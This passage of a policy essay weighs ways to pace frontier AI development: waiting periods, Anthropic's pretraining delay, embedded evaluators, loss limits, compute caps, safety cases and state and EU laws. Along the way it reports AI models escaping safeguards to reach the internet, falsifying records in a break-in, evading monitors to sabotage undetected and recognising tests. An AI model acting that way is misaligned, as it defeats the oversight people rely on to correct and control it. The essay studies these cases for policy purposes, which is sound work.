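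None of this comes near the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.1 days. At that rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The wait would probably need to be even longer, because each day of waiting adds less delay as the wait grows (2.6 days for a 14-day wait, compared with 2.1 for a 60-day one). The AI Futures Project has suggested allowing only models trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research, which is closer to what Amodei's aim requires. The power to lengthen the wait may therefore matter more than the initial 60 to 90 days.

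### Six more weeks before pretraining

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that its next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security" than the company then had. It wanted time mainly to protect the new model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy, and to improve the model's alignment.

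Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI, by contrast, had delayed training in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. A trigger with a safety margin should lead a company to act before anything has gone wrong. However, Anthropic hasn't published the standard in a form that would let outsiders tell whether its model meets it. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

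Anthropic has made other changes that suggest it is serious about the delay. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including some of the most senior. It found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that number means little unless we know how severe they were. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests.

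Lifland's modelling suggests that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The figure is so small because Anthropic's staff and models can keep looking for better training methods and improving existing models during the delay. When pretraining starts in January, it can use whatever they have learned, so the new model may be better than the one Anthropic would have started in November. The delay also happens only once, while a waiting period would apply to each new model.

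Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since Anthropic could lose customers by waiting six weeks without much changing when the industry reaches dangerous capabilities. The delay is also meant to improve security, so its effect on capabilities is a poor measure of its value. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its models much harder to steal, the delay could be well worth it, because none of the company's safeguards would apply to a stolen model.

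A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so serious that someone would blow the whistle. The prospect of a whistleblower offers some protection, but it is much weaker than an outside check. Investors didn't seem worried about the cost. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement.

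### Who checks the company

Embedded evaluators could answer that reader's question, because they could see which training runs were under way. They could also check the logs for any use of a new model for research during its 14-day wait. Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on September 18 and began giving METR access in October. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them.

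Dave Karpf, a long-standing critic of technology executives' manifestos, doubts that this will work. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much for similar work will eventually apply to join the company. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from people with a large stake in Anthropic. Amodei compares the evaluators to supervisors inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose heavy fines. He thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in an accounting scandal.

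Karpf also cites *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), which argues that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. METR has about 35employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, and it has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at those companies.

There are some good replies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's record is better evidence of independence. METR questioned the conclusions about automated research in both Anthropic's February and August risk reports, which an evaluator anxious to please its host probably would not have done. The team's size is a serious problem for overseeing everything Anthropic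 does, but six people with good access to the logs could probably check a rule as narrow as the 14-day wait.

The public still depends heavily on Anthropic's consent for information. InternetUA quotes Anthropic as saying it can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. But METR reports that for its October assessment, which Anthropic redacted heavily, the company could remove any non-public information. METR could at least disclose the redactions and share its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

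Amodei's November principles largely answer Karpf's point about force, since they would make access compulsory and let the government act on what evaluators find. Until such a law exists, Anthropic could end the arrangement. Doing so publicly would be embarrassing, especially for a company that has just sold shares, but embarrassment is a weaker deterrent than a fine. Anthropic could strengthen the arrangement now by signing a contract that it couldn't end early.

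Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. Accenture makes money by helping clients adopt AI, so its independence needs at least as much scrutiny as METR's. A regulator could charge every frontier company a fee, then choose and pay the evaluators itself. Evaluators could also agree not to work for a company for a year or two after assessing it.

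Karpf's charge that the proposals all benefit Anthropic is partly right. A law requiring embedded evaluators would cost Anthropic little, because it already has them, and smaller rivals might find them harder to afford. But the proposed waiting period would be at least four times as long as Anthropic's own, and it could restrict a company in the lead more than one whose new model was only catching up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, which makes it harder to call the principles an attempt to escape stricter rules.

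## Training loss, research compute and safety cases as shared limits

A waiting period restricts how soon a company can use a new model for research, but not how capable the model can be or how much the company can spend on improving it. To agree on limits to capability or spending, rival companies need something they can all measure in the same way. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht divides the options into input limits, which restrict the resources that go into AI development; safety gates, which block a step until the developer has shown that it is safe; and speed limits, which restrict how fast capabilities advance.

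By late November 2026, AI researchers were debating three limits that companies could share.

| Part of the trigger | Limit on pretraining loss | Cap on research compute | Safety-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | How badly a model predicts unseen text, plus other measurements | Share of computing power spent on making models more capable | How convincing the developer's argument for safety is |
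| Threshold | Not yet set | 15% in the most detailed proposal | Left to the auditors' judgement |
| Judge | Not named | An independent auditor | Outside auditors |
| Required response | Developers train no model past the limit | Developers move computing power to customers and safety research | The developer halts until it has answered the auditors' concerns |
| Exit condition | A milestone in understanding and monitoring models | None, though a more durable system is supposed to follow | The auditors accept the argument |

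The cap on research compute is an input limit, and the safety-case rule is a gate. The loss limit combines a capability threshold with a gate at that threshold. It would be a true speed limit only if it capped how much loss could fall each year.

### Why training compute stopped working as a threshold

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the older candidate for a shared limit. Several laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations. But on December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26, and in many cases far fewer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that he said people often overestimate the computing power behind the company's models.

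The threshold misses these models because the same number of operations produces a better model each year. Anthropic's policy gives an example of a normal year in which algorithms improve threefold. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26 model with about 3.3 × 10^25 operations one year later and 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. A law would have to cut its threshold by two thirds every year to keep covering models of the same ability. Developers also differ in efficiency, so an efficient company's model could fall below the threshold despite being much stronger than a wasteful company's model above it.

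Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities, but that compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because companies use a great deal of computing power on experiments that lead to better algorithms. Counting the operations in one training run leaves those experiments out. A limit could instead be based on the results of training or on all the computing power used for research.

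### Pachocki's common limits

During pretraining, a model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token it assigns a probability to every possibility. The loss on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the one that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text the model has not seen, and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the correct tokens. Researchers also call L the log-perplexity. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, e^(−L) is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) the model gives to the correct token.

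On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published company figures of a kind that AI companies had rarely shared. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that the figures would help competitors but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures. The last column below is calculated from the formula.

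| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Future models that Pachocki expects to be transformative | About 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The percentages rise slowly, but small gains multiply over a long text. A model at 0.76 would typically give the correct 20-token line of code about 20 times the probability that GPT-4 gave it (e^(0.15 × 20)).

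Pachocki argues that training a model is essentially training a compressor, because a system that predicts text well can also store it in less space. On this view, most other techniques only harness the intelligence that compression produces. Loss could therefore serve as a common measure of general intelligence, however much of the research AI had done. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, and a test that every new model passes can't serve as a limit. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss hasn't had this problem so far.

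*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal, which is a few sentences long. Developers would commit to common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone, and further limits would follow. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse as models approach the 0.68–0.70 window, and models to become more aware of when they are being tested or trained.

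That is a sensible kind of exit condition, because it concerns the safeguard most likely to fail. Astra can already control what it writes in its reasoning better than its predecessor could. But developing a new monitor is much easier than showing that it works. A firmer milestone would require the new monitor, for example, to catch 95% of staged sabotage by a model trying to hide it, in tests that the developer did not design. The proposal doesn't go that far, and it doesn't specify the limit or the judge. Three OpenAI employees quickly explained that the company wasn't making a specific proposal.

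Developers may reach this limit soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would predict a slowdown instead. At the recent rate, a developer would get from a loss of 0.76 to Pachocki's window in five or six months, compared with roughly three years at the earlier rate.

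The recent slope depends on few data points, since OpenAI published data on only 13 models. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that its test text, taken from its own code, is small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts Ord's explanation but accepts that it is possible. METR also found a speed-up at Anthropic, which makes it less likely that the curve's shape is due purely to measurement, though that finding concerns a different company and a different measure.

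### What a loss limit would miss

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve, which includes three unreleased models from August, September and November. He likes loss as a research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he gives three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The Japanese news site oaoage summarises these drawbacks and his figures.

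The most basic drawback of training loss as a limit is that it doesn't measure what a model later learns through reinforcement learning. The scores below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of their loss curves but not the levels.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
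|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude models gained ten points with almost no change in loss. The OpenAI models are a worse problem for the proposal, because the score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while loss fell by only 0.002. An agreement between companies never to train a model with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5, which scored 137, and allowed o3, which scored 149.

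Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which its models improved enormously. Pachocki's claim that surprising capabilities come mainly from better compression fits 2026 much better than the years before. His phrase "and other measurements" could cover those earlier years, but then the other measurements would have to reflect much of the improvement that pretraining loss didn't.

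Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer can change the loss without changing the model's abilities much, by altering the mix of training text or the format of the test. Even honest companies will get different losses if they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company divides a document into 1,300 tokens and its model has a loss of 0.80 per token, for a total of 1,040. A rival's model compresses the document equally well, but the rival divides it into 1,600 tokens. Its loss is 1,040/1,600, or 0.65 per token, which would already be beyond Pachocki's window. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix the tokenization problem.

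Deliberate gaming is harder to prevent. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman suggests that a developer could easily raise a model's loss while barely harming the abilities it cares about. For instance, it might train a little less on text that resembles the test. Davidmanheim agrees that a developer could sabotage its score on a known text but thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to manipulate. If an auditor kept the test text secret and changed it often, the developer would have to make its model worse at predicting text in general to raise the loss, which would be a real sacrifice. Secrecy wouldn't help detect gains from reinforcement learning, though, because loss doesn't capture them on any text.

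The third drawback Kaplan gives for a loss limit is that capping pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The Hugging Face break-in gives this worry some support, because OpenAI found that training had reinforced its models' habit of cheating. Reinforcement learning makes cheating possible because it rewards models for passing tests, whereas pretraining only trains them to predict text.

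Companies could also use the delay to find better training methods. Once they reached the milestone, their first new model might far exceed the old limit. Stein-Perlman adds that China could steal the accumulated methods, which would probably end the agreement. This objection applies to any limit on finished models, and it is the main reason to restrict research instead.

Kaplan prefers to combine measures of general capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also plans to share data with OpenAI and other companies. The combination is a better gauge of the danger than training loss alone, though somebody would still have to decide what to do when the measures disagreed. Training loss seems most useful as an early warning. If a company's training loss suddenly falls much faster than before, regulators should ask why, whether or not the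 company has exceeded a set limit. Companies would also have less reason to manipulate their loss figures if a sudden drop led only to questions.

### A cap on research compute

Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project propose to limit research directly. Their scheme, which Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, call verified compute allocation disclosures, has three steps:

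1. The company logs every job that runs on its AI chips, with details such as who ran it, on what type of chip and for how long.
2. AI systems and human reviewers classify each job as capabilities research or something else. They convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, so that an hour on a newer chip counts for more.
3. The company publishes the totals, and an independent auditor verifies them.

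The same disclosures make it possible to cap research compute. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company cuts the share of its computing power used for capabilities research from 64% to 19%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period of very rapid self-improvement, by about a year. Gould and Bostock estimated a much shorter delay of 126 days from a 60-day waiting period, but their figure is for superintelligence, a different milestone.

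They expect a year to be "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover" and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable. They also published the scheme quickly and aren't very confident in any of its details, so the one-year figure is best treated as a sign that a cap of this size would have a substantial effect, not as a forecast.

A cap on research compute has two advantages over a limit on training loss. It slows the search for better algorithms as well as the training of larger models, so less progress accumulates while it is in force. Companies can also earn money from the computing power they stop using for research, so the cap costs them much less than leaving chips idle would.

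But a cap set as a percentage of total compute rises as the total grows. A company that cuts its research share from 64% to 15% reduces its research compute by about 77%. If its total compute doubles every year, its research compute will return to the original level after about two years. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) mentions a version that avoids this, in which the compute a company uses for AI research could not exceed 10% of the compute it had at the end of 2026. This cap would become a smaller share of the company's compute each year, but it wouldn't stop progress, because better algorithms would still let researchers do more with the same chips.

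The AI Futures Project had outlined a stricter version in July, in *How to pace the US frontier*. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they published. Only 5% would be left for capabilities. The government would measure what models could do and adjust the percentages. The post also describes a complete pause, in which companies would use all their computing power to serve customers.

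### How companies could get around a cap

The simplest way for a company to evade the limits is to hide chips or lie about their use. An auditor could compare the company's logs with its chip purchases, cloud contracts and electricity use, and whistleblowers might report a large hidden data centre. Research that the company had openly logged under another name would be much harder to find.

For example, suppose a team trains a model to explain its reasoning more clearly, and the work also makes the model better at long tasks. The company would like to call this safety research. Larsen and Dean would count it as capabilities research, because their category includes any work that improves capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would similarly rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than leave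 work that speeds up AI outside the cap. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities research, but then the company would have no reason to move computing power to safety research or customers.

The strict definition discourages some useful safety work, because that work has to compete with capabilities research for the same 15%. The July post's rule that companies must publish safety research offers a way around this. A company could still label capabilities research as safety research, but it would pay for the computing power and its competitors would get the results for free. However, full publication might lead researchers to avoid studying the company's most advanced systems, which most need study, so as not to reveal how they work.

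A company could also use its customers to get around the rule. It could let an outside firm use its model to generate and grade training data, count the work as serving a customer, and buy the data back. It could also train on the logs of ordinary customers. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data while the rule applied. A company could also generate a large stock of training data before the rule took effect, and no audit of later work would detect that.

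Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little computing power as negligible. This is reasonable while progress depends on large experiments, but may become less so. Pachocki thinks AI could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics, and a mathematical proof can take very little compute compared with a training run. If a model could find a much better algorithm mostly by reasoning, a company might make large gains within a 5% compute allowance. A cap would therefore work best alongside some measure of results, and a sudden fall in training loss would be a good sign that the cap was failing.

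### Safety cases and Westover's objections

Amodei prefers a gate to a cap. Under the last of his five principles, the government would block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. Anthropic's wider policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had argued in June that laws requiring companies only to disclose their safety practices were no longer enough.

A gate gives companies a strong incentive to invest in safety, because nobody has to slow down if safety keeps up with capabilities. A cap doesn't, because it applies equally to a company whose models are well understood and to one whose models are trying to escape. The AI Futures Project's July post gives the example of a company that catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to itself. Using fewer chips would help a little, but the company needs to withdraw the model until it has a solution. A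 safety-case rule could require that, and could also reward designs that are slower but easier to monitor.

It would also make the delay come later, when time is more valuable because mistakes are more dangerous and the models can help more with safety research. According to the same post, a constant cap gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak.

In a November post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Westover argues against relying on safety cases now. Under the rule Westover criticizes, a developer must convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape human control before deploying it. If the auditors aren't convinced, the developer must halt development until it has addressed their concerns.

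One of Westover's two main objections is that this approach slows development too late. A driver heading for a cliff should brake well before the edge, even with a perfect view of it, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. A company can also cause harm without deploying anything, because if its security is poor, spies can steal its algorithms and build a dangerous model. Competitors will find it hard to believe a company that promises to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now has already given something up. A late and sudden halt would also leave governments little time to coordinate.

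Much of this objection depends on where the gate is set. Amodei's version covers training as well as deployment and asks for matching improvements in security. A government could also set the capability threshold well below the dangerous level, as with any trigger whose safeguards take time to build. The July post goes further, proposing to assess the risk from all of a company's activities over a future period, including the risk of theft. So a well-drafted gate could avoid most of the problem. The point about credibility is harder to answer, because a gate that no model has reached is no evidence of whether the company will stop there.

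Westover's other main objection, which is more serious, is that nobody currently knows how to make a compelling case, even in theory, that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. The case is easy to make for a weak model, because testers can show that it couldn't do much harm even if it tried. Once a model can break into well-defended networks, the developer must argue either that it wouldn't try to or that the safeguards would stop it. If the model can recognise tests, its good behaviour in them is weak evidence that it wouldn't try. Safeguards can also fail, as when GPT-6 Astra was told by testers to evade the monitors and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected.

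Under these conditions, the rule's effect depends almost entirely on how strict the auditors are. Auditors who insisted on sound proof would have to block every very capable model, which would amount to a ban, while auditors who accepted the best argument available would approve most of them. Westover expects the second outcome, because billions of dollars would depend on each decision and auditors would have no agreed standard to help them resist the pressure. Companies would then "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Vague standards might also let officials treat a favoured company more leniently.

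Repeated attempts would make this worse. If auditors wrongly accept a bad safety case 10% of the time, and a company can revise and resubmit it, its chance of approval over five independent attempts is about 41% (1 − 0.9^5). Real attempts wouldn't be independent, but a gate should still require new evidence about the model before each new attempt, not just a better-written argument.

A numerical limit on risk would still be hard to apply. The July post suggests, as an example, a maximum existential risk of about 1% per company per month, as estimated by several outside assessors. If three companies each stayed at that limit, the combined risk would reach about 40% in 17 months, so the limit is extremely high by the standards of any other industry. Yet assessors would struggle to tell whether a company's true monthly risk was 1%, 0.1% or 5%, as the rule would require.

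The two posts disagree less than they seem to. The July post says a well-implemented risk limit would be ideal, but warns that it would take longer to prepare and that companies would pressure the assessors. Westover wants governments to restrict research immediately, by limiting either compute or the use of recent models, and to develop a proper science of risk assessment in the meantime. Westover admits that safety cases could pause AI for too long, which might let an adversary get ahead.

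Westover's order of events seems better than relying on gates from the start, because it is easier to judge whether a company has used 15% of its chips for research than whether its model has hidden goals. But a cap has no built-in end point, and keeping it after researchers have learned to make sound safety cases would needlessly delay useful models. It would make sense to adopt the cap with a commitment to replace it with gates once independent assessors have shown, on models with deliberately planted flaws, that they can tell safe models from dangerous ones.

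### What outsiders can check

All three limits depend on figures from inside the companies. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three for regular publication, with a snapshot of the company's own results:

- how much of its AI research AI itself performs;
- how well the company can oversee, and intervene in, the actions of AI agents on its systems;
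- how it divides its computing power between different uses.

Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic published its methods so that other developers could measure the same things, a necessary step towards any shared limit. But earlier data from Anthropic shows that the choice of metric matters a great deal.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Neither number would make a good trigger. Claude's share of the code can rise only from 80% to 100%, however much faster research becomes. Anthropic says the increase in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll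 of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it, an estimate the company also suspected was too high.

In a more relevant test, Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude what it would have done next. Claude's suggestion was judged better than the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This test comes closer to measuring research judgement, the part of the work that people still mostly do. But each figure has a margin of error of about eight points because the sample is small, Anthropic chose only cases where the human had gone wrong, and the judge was another copy of Claude. An outsider would need the original records to check whether it judged fairly.

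METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the best attempt so far to measure the speed-up from outside. It began in August, before METR had employee-level access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time researchers spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the researchers didn't try the unreleased models themselves.

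METR's estimate that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before came with wide uncertainty.

| Method | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also believable |
| Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Index scores for models from all developers | 1.4 times |

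METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. This is further evidence that a training-compute threshold would have missed the speed-up. The researchers also found no shortage of data or computing power that seemed likely to slow progress.

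These intervals show how hard it would be to use a doubled rate of progress as a shared trigger. If the 95% interval keeps the same proportions, the central estimate would have to reach about 2.5 times the old rate before an assessor could be confident that the rate had at least doubled, and fall below about 1.4 times before they could be confident that it hadn't. Between those values, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. A rule that required proof of doubling would let a company continue at an estimated 2.4 times the old rate, while a rule that required proof that the rate hadn't doubled would stop it at 1.5 times. Anyone who writes such a trigger should assign the burden of proof in advance, because better data may not settle the question.

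Readers can't narrow the range themselves because Anthropic's heavy redactions cover key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. The estimates of algorithmic progress would be among the most useful facts for setting a shared limit, because algorithms now contribute so much of the progress. A regulator bound by confidentiality could see these estimates without publishing them, but rival companies would then have to trust the regulator.

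METR admitted that its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence. It also disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It deserves credit for these disclosures, but a shared limit with billions of dollars at stake should not depend on an assessor's willingness to risk its access.

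Computing power should be easier to check. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and a possible way to pace development. METR had planned to examine how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The company may have had a good reason, and its own published snapshot covers the same subject. But a cap on research compute would require an independent check of that division, and auditors would need a right to carry it out that the company couldn't withdraw.

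## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union

A law is the surest way to give outsiders a right of inspection that a company can't withdraw. California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws on frontier AI, but only the EU's lets a government test a model for itself or take it off the market. All three mostly make companies write their own rules and then penalise them for breaking those rules. None sets a level of capability at which every developer must stop.

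### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than that, so the definition may not cover them. A company that trains a frontier model is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has many more duties.

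The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
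- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These numbers are far lower than those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but California's definition is narrow in other ways. If a model carried out 1,000 unconnected frauds of $5 million each, the victims would lose $5 billion, but no single incident would come close to $1 billion. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack would probably not count either, because people would be overseeing it. The definition also excludes falls in share prices and help that consists of information already available elsewhere. It does not list manipulation, unemployment or the concentration of power.

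California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer chooses the thresholds, but it must then comply with its framework. If the framework contains a halt clause like OpenAI's, ignoring that clause breaks the law. Nothing else in SB 53 can require a company to stop.

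However, the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A company can also delete its pause clause if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic replaced its pause clause in February 2026, and did not prevent the change.

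This kind of rule rewards companies for promising little. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The complaint says OpenAI released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control. If that is right, OpenAI may have broken the law largely because it made the commitment. A company with a vaguer framework could have released the same models legally.

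### Why California chose disclosure

Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to report incidents within 72 hours, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. SB 53, which state senator Scott Wiener also wrote, requires neither. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the new bill too.

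There is a serious argument for a law like this. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave people unprotected. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose evidence, and relies on the government to check it. That evidence should then help lawmakers write better laws.

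SB 53 is weak on checking whether companies comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. That seems mostly right, because SB 53 gives the state no power to test a model. It does protect employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, which could be valuable where many staff are already worried. Singer and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen independent evaluation and to prepare for recursive self-improvement, which SB 53 doesn't mention.

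### What developers must report

In California, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

1. someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
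2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The first three require harm to have happened already. If someone stole the weights of even a very dangerous model, its developer would not have to report the theft under this rule as long as nobody was hurt. The separate definition for whistleblowers is wider and includes thefts that cause a loss of property.

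Of the kinds of incident that developers must report under California's SB 53, only the fourth, a model deceiving its developer, gives a warning before any harm. The break-in at Hugging Face was a good test of this provision because some of the agents had falsified records, although nobody had designed the test to elicit deception. But California said the incident fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State Senator Scott Wiener thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the break-in it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

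OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the AI Act, as Euractiv reported. The EU's Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that companies can use to comply with the Act, covers more kinds of incident and usually sets shorter deadlines for a first report.

| Event involving a model | California | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, but only if it meets one of the four definitions | 2 days |
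| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 15 days, but only if it meets one of the four definitions | 5 days |
| Loss of control that kills someone | 15 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days, but only if it meets one of the four definitions | 15 days |

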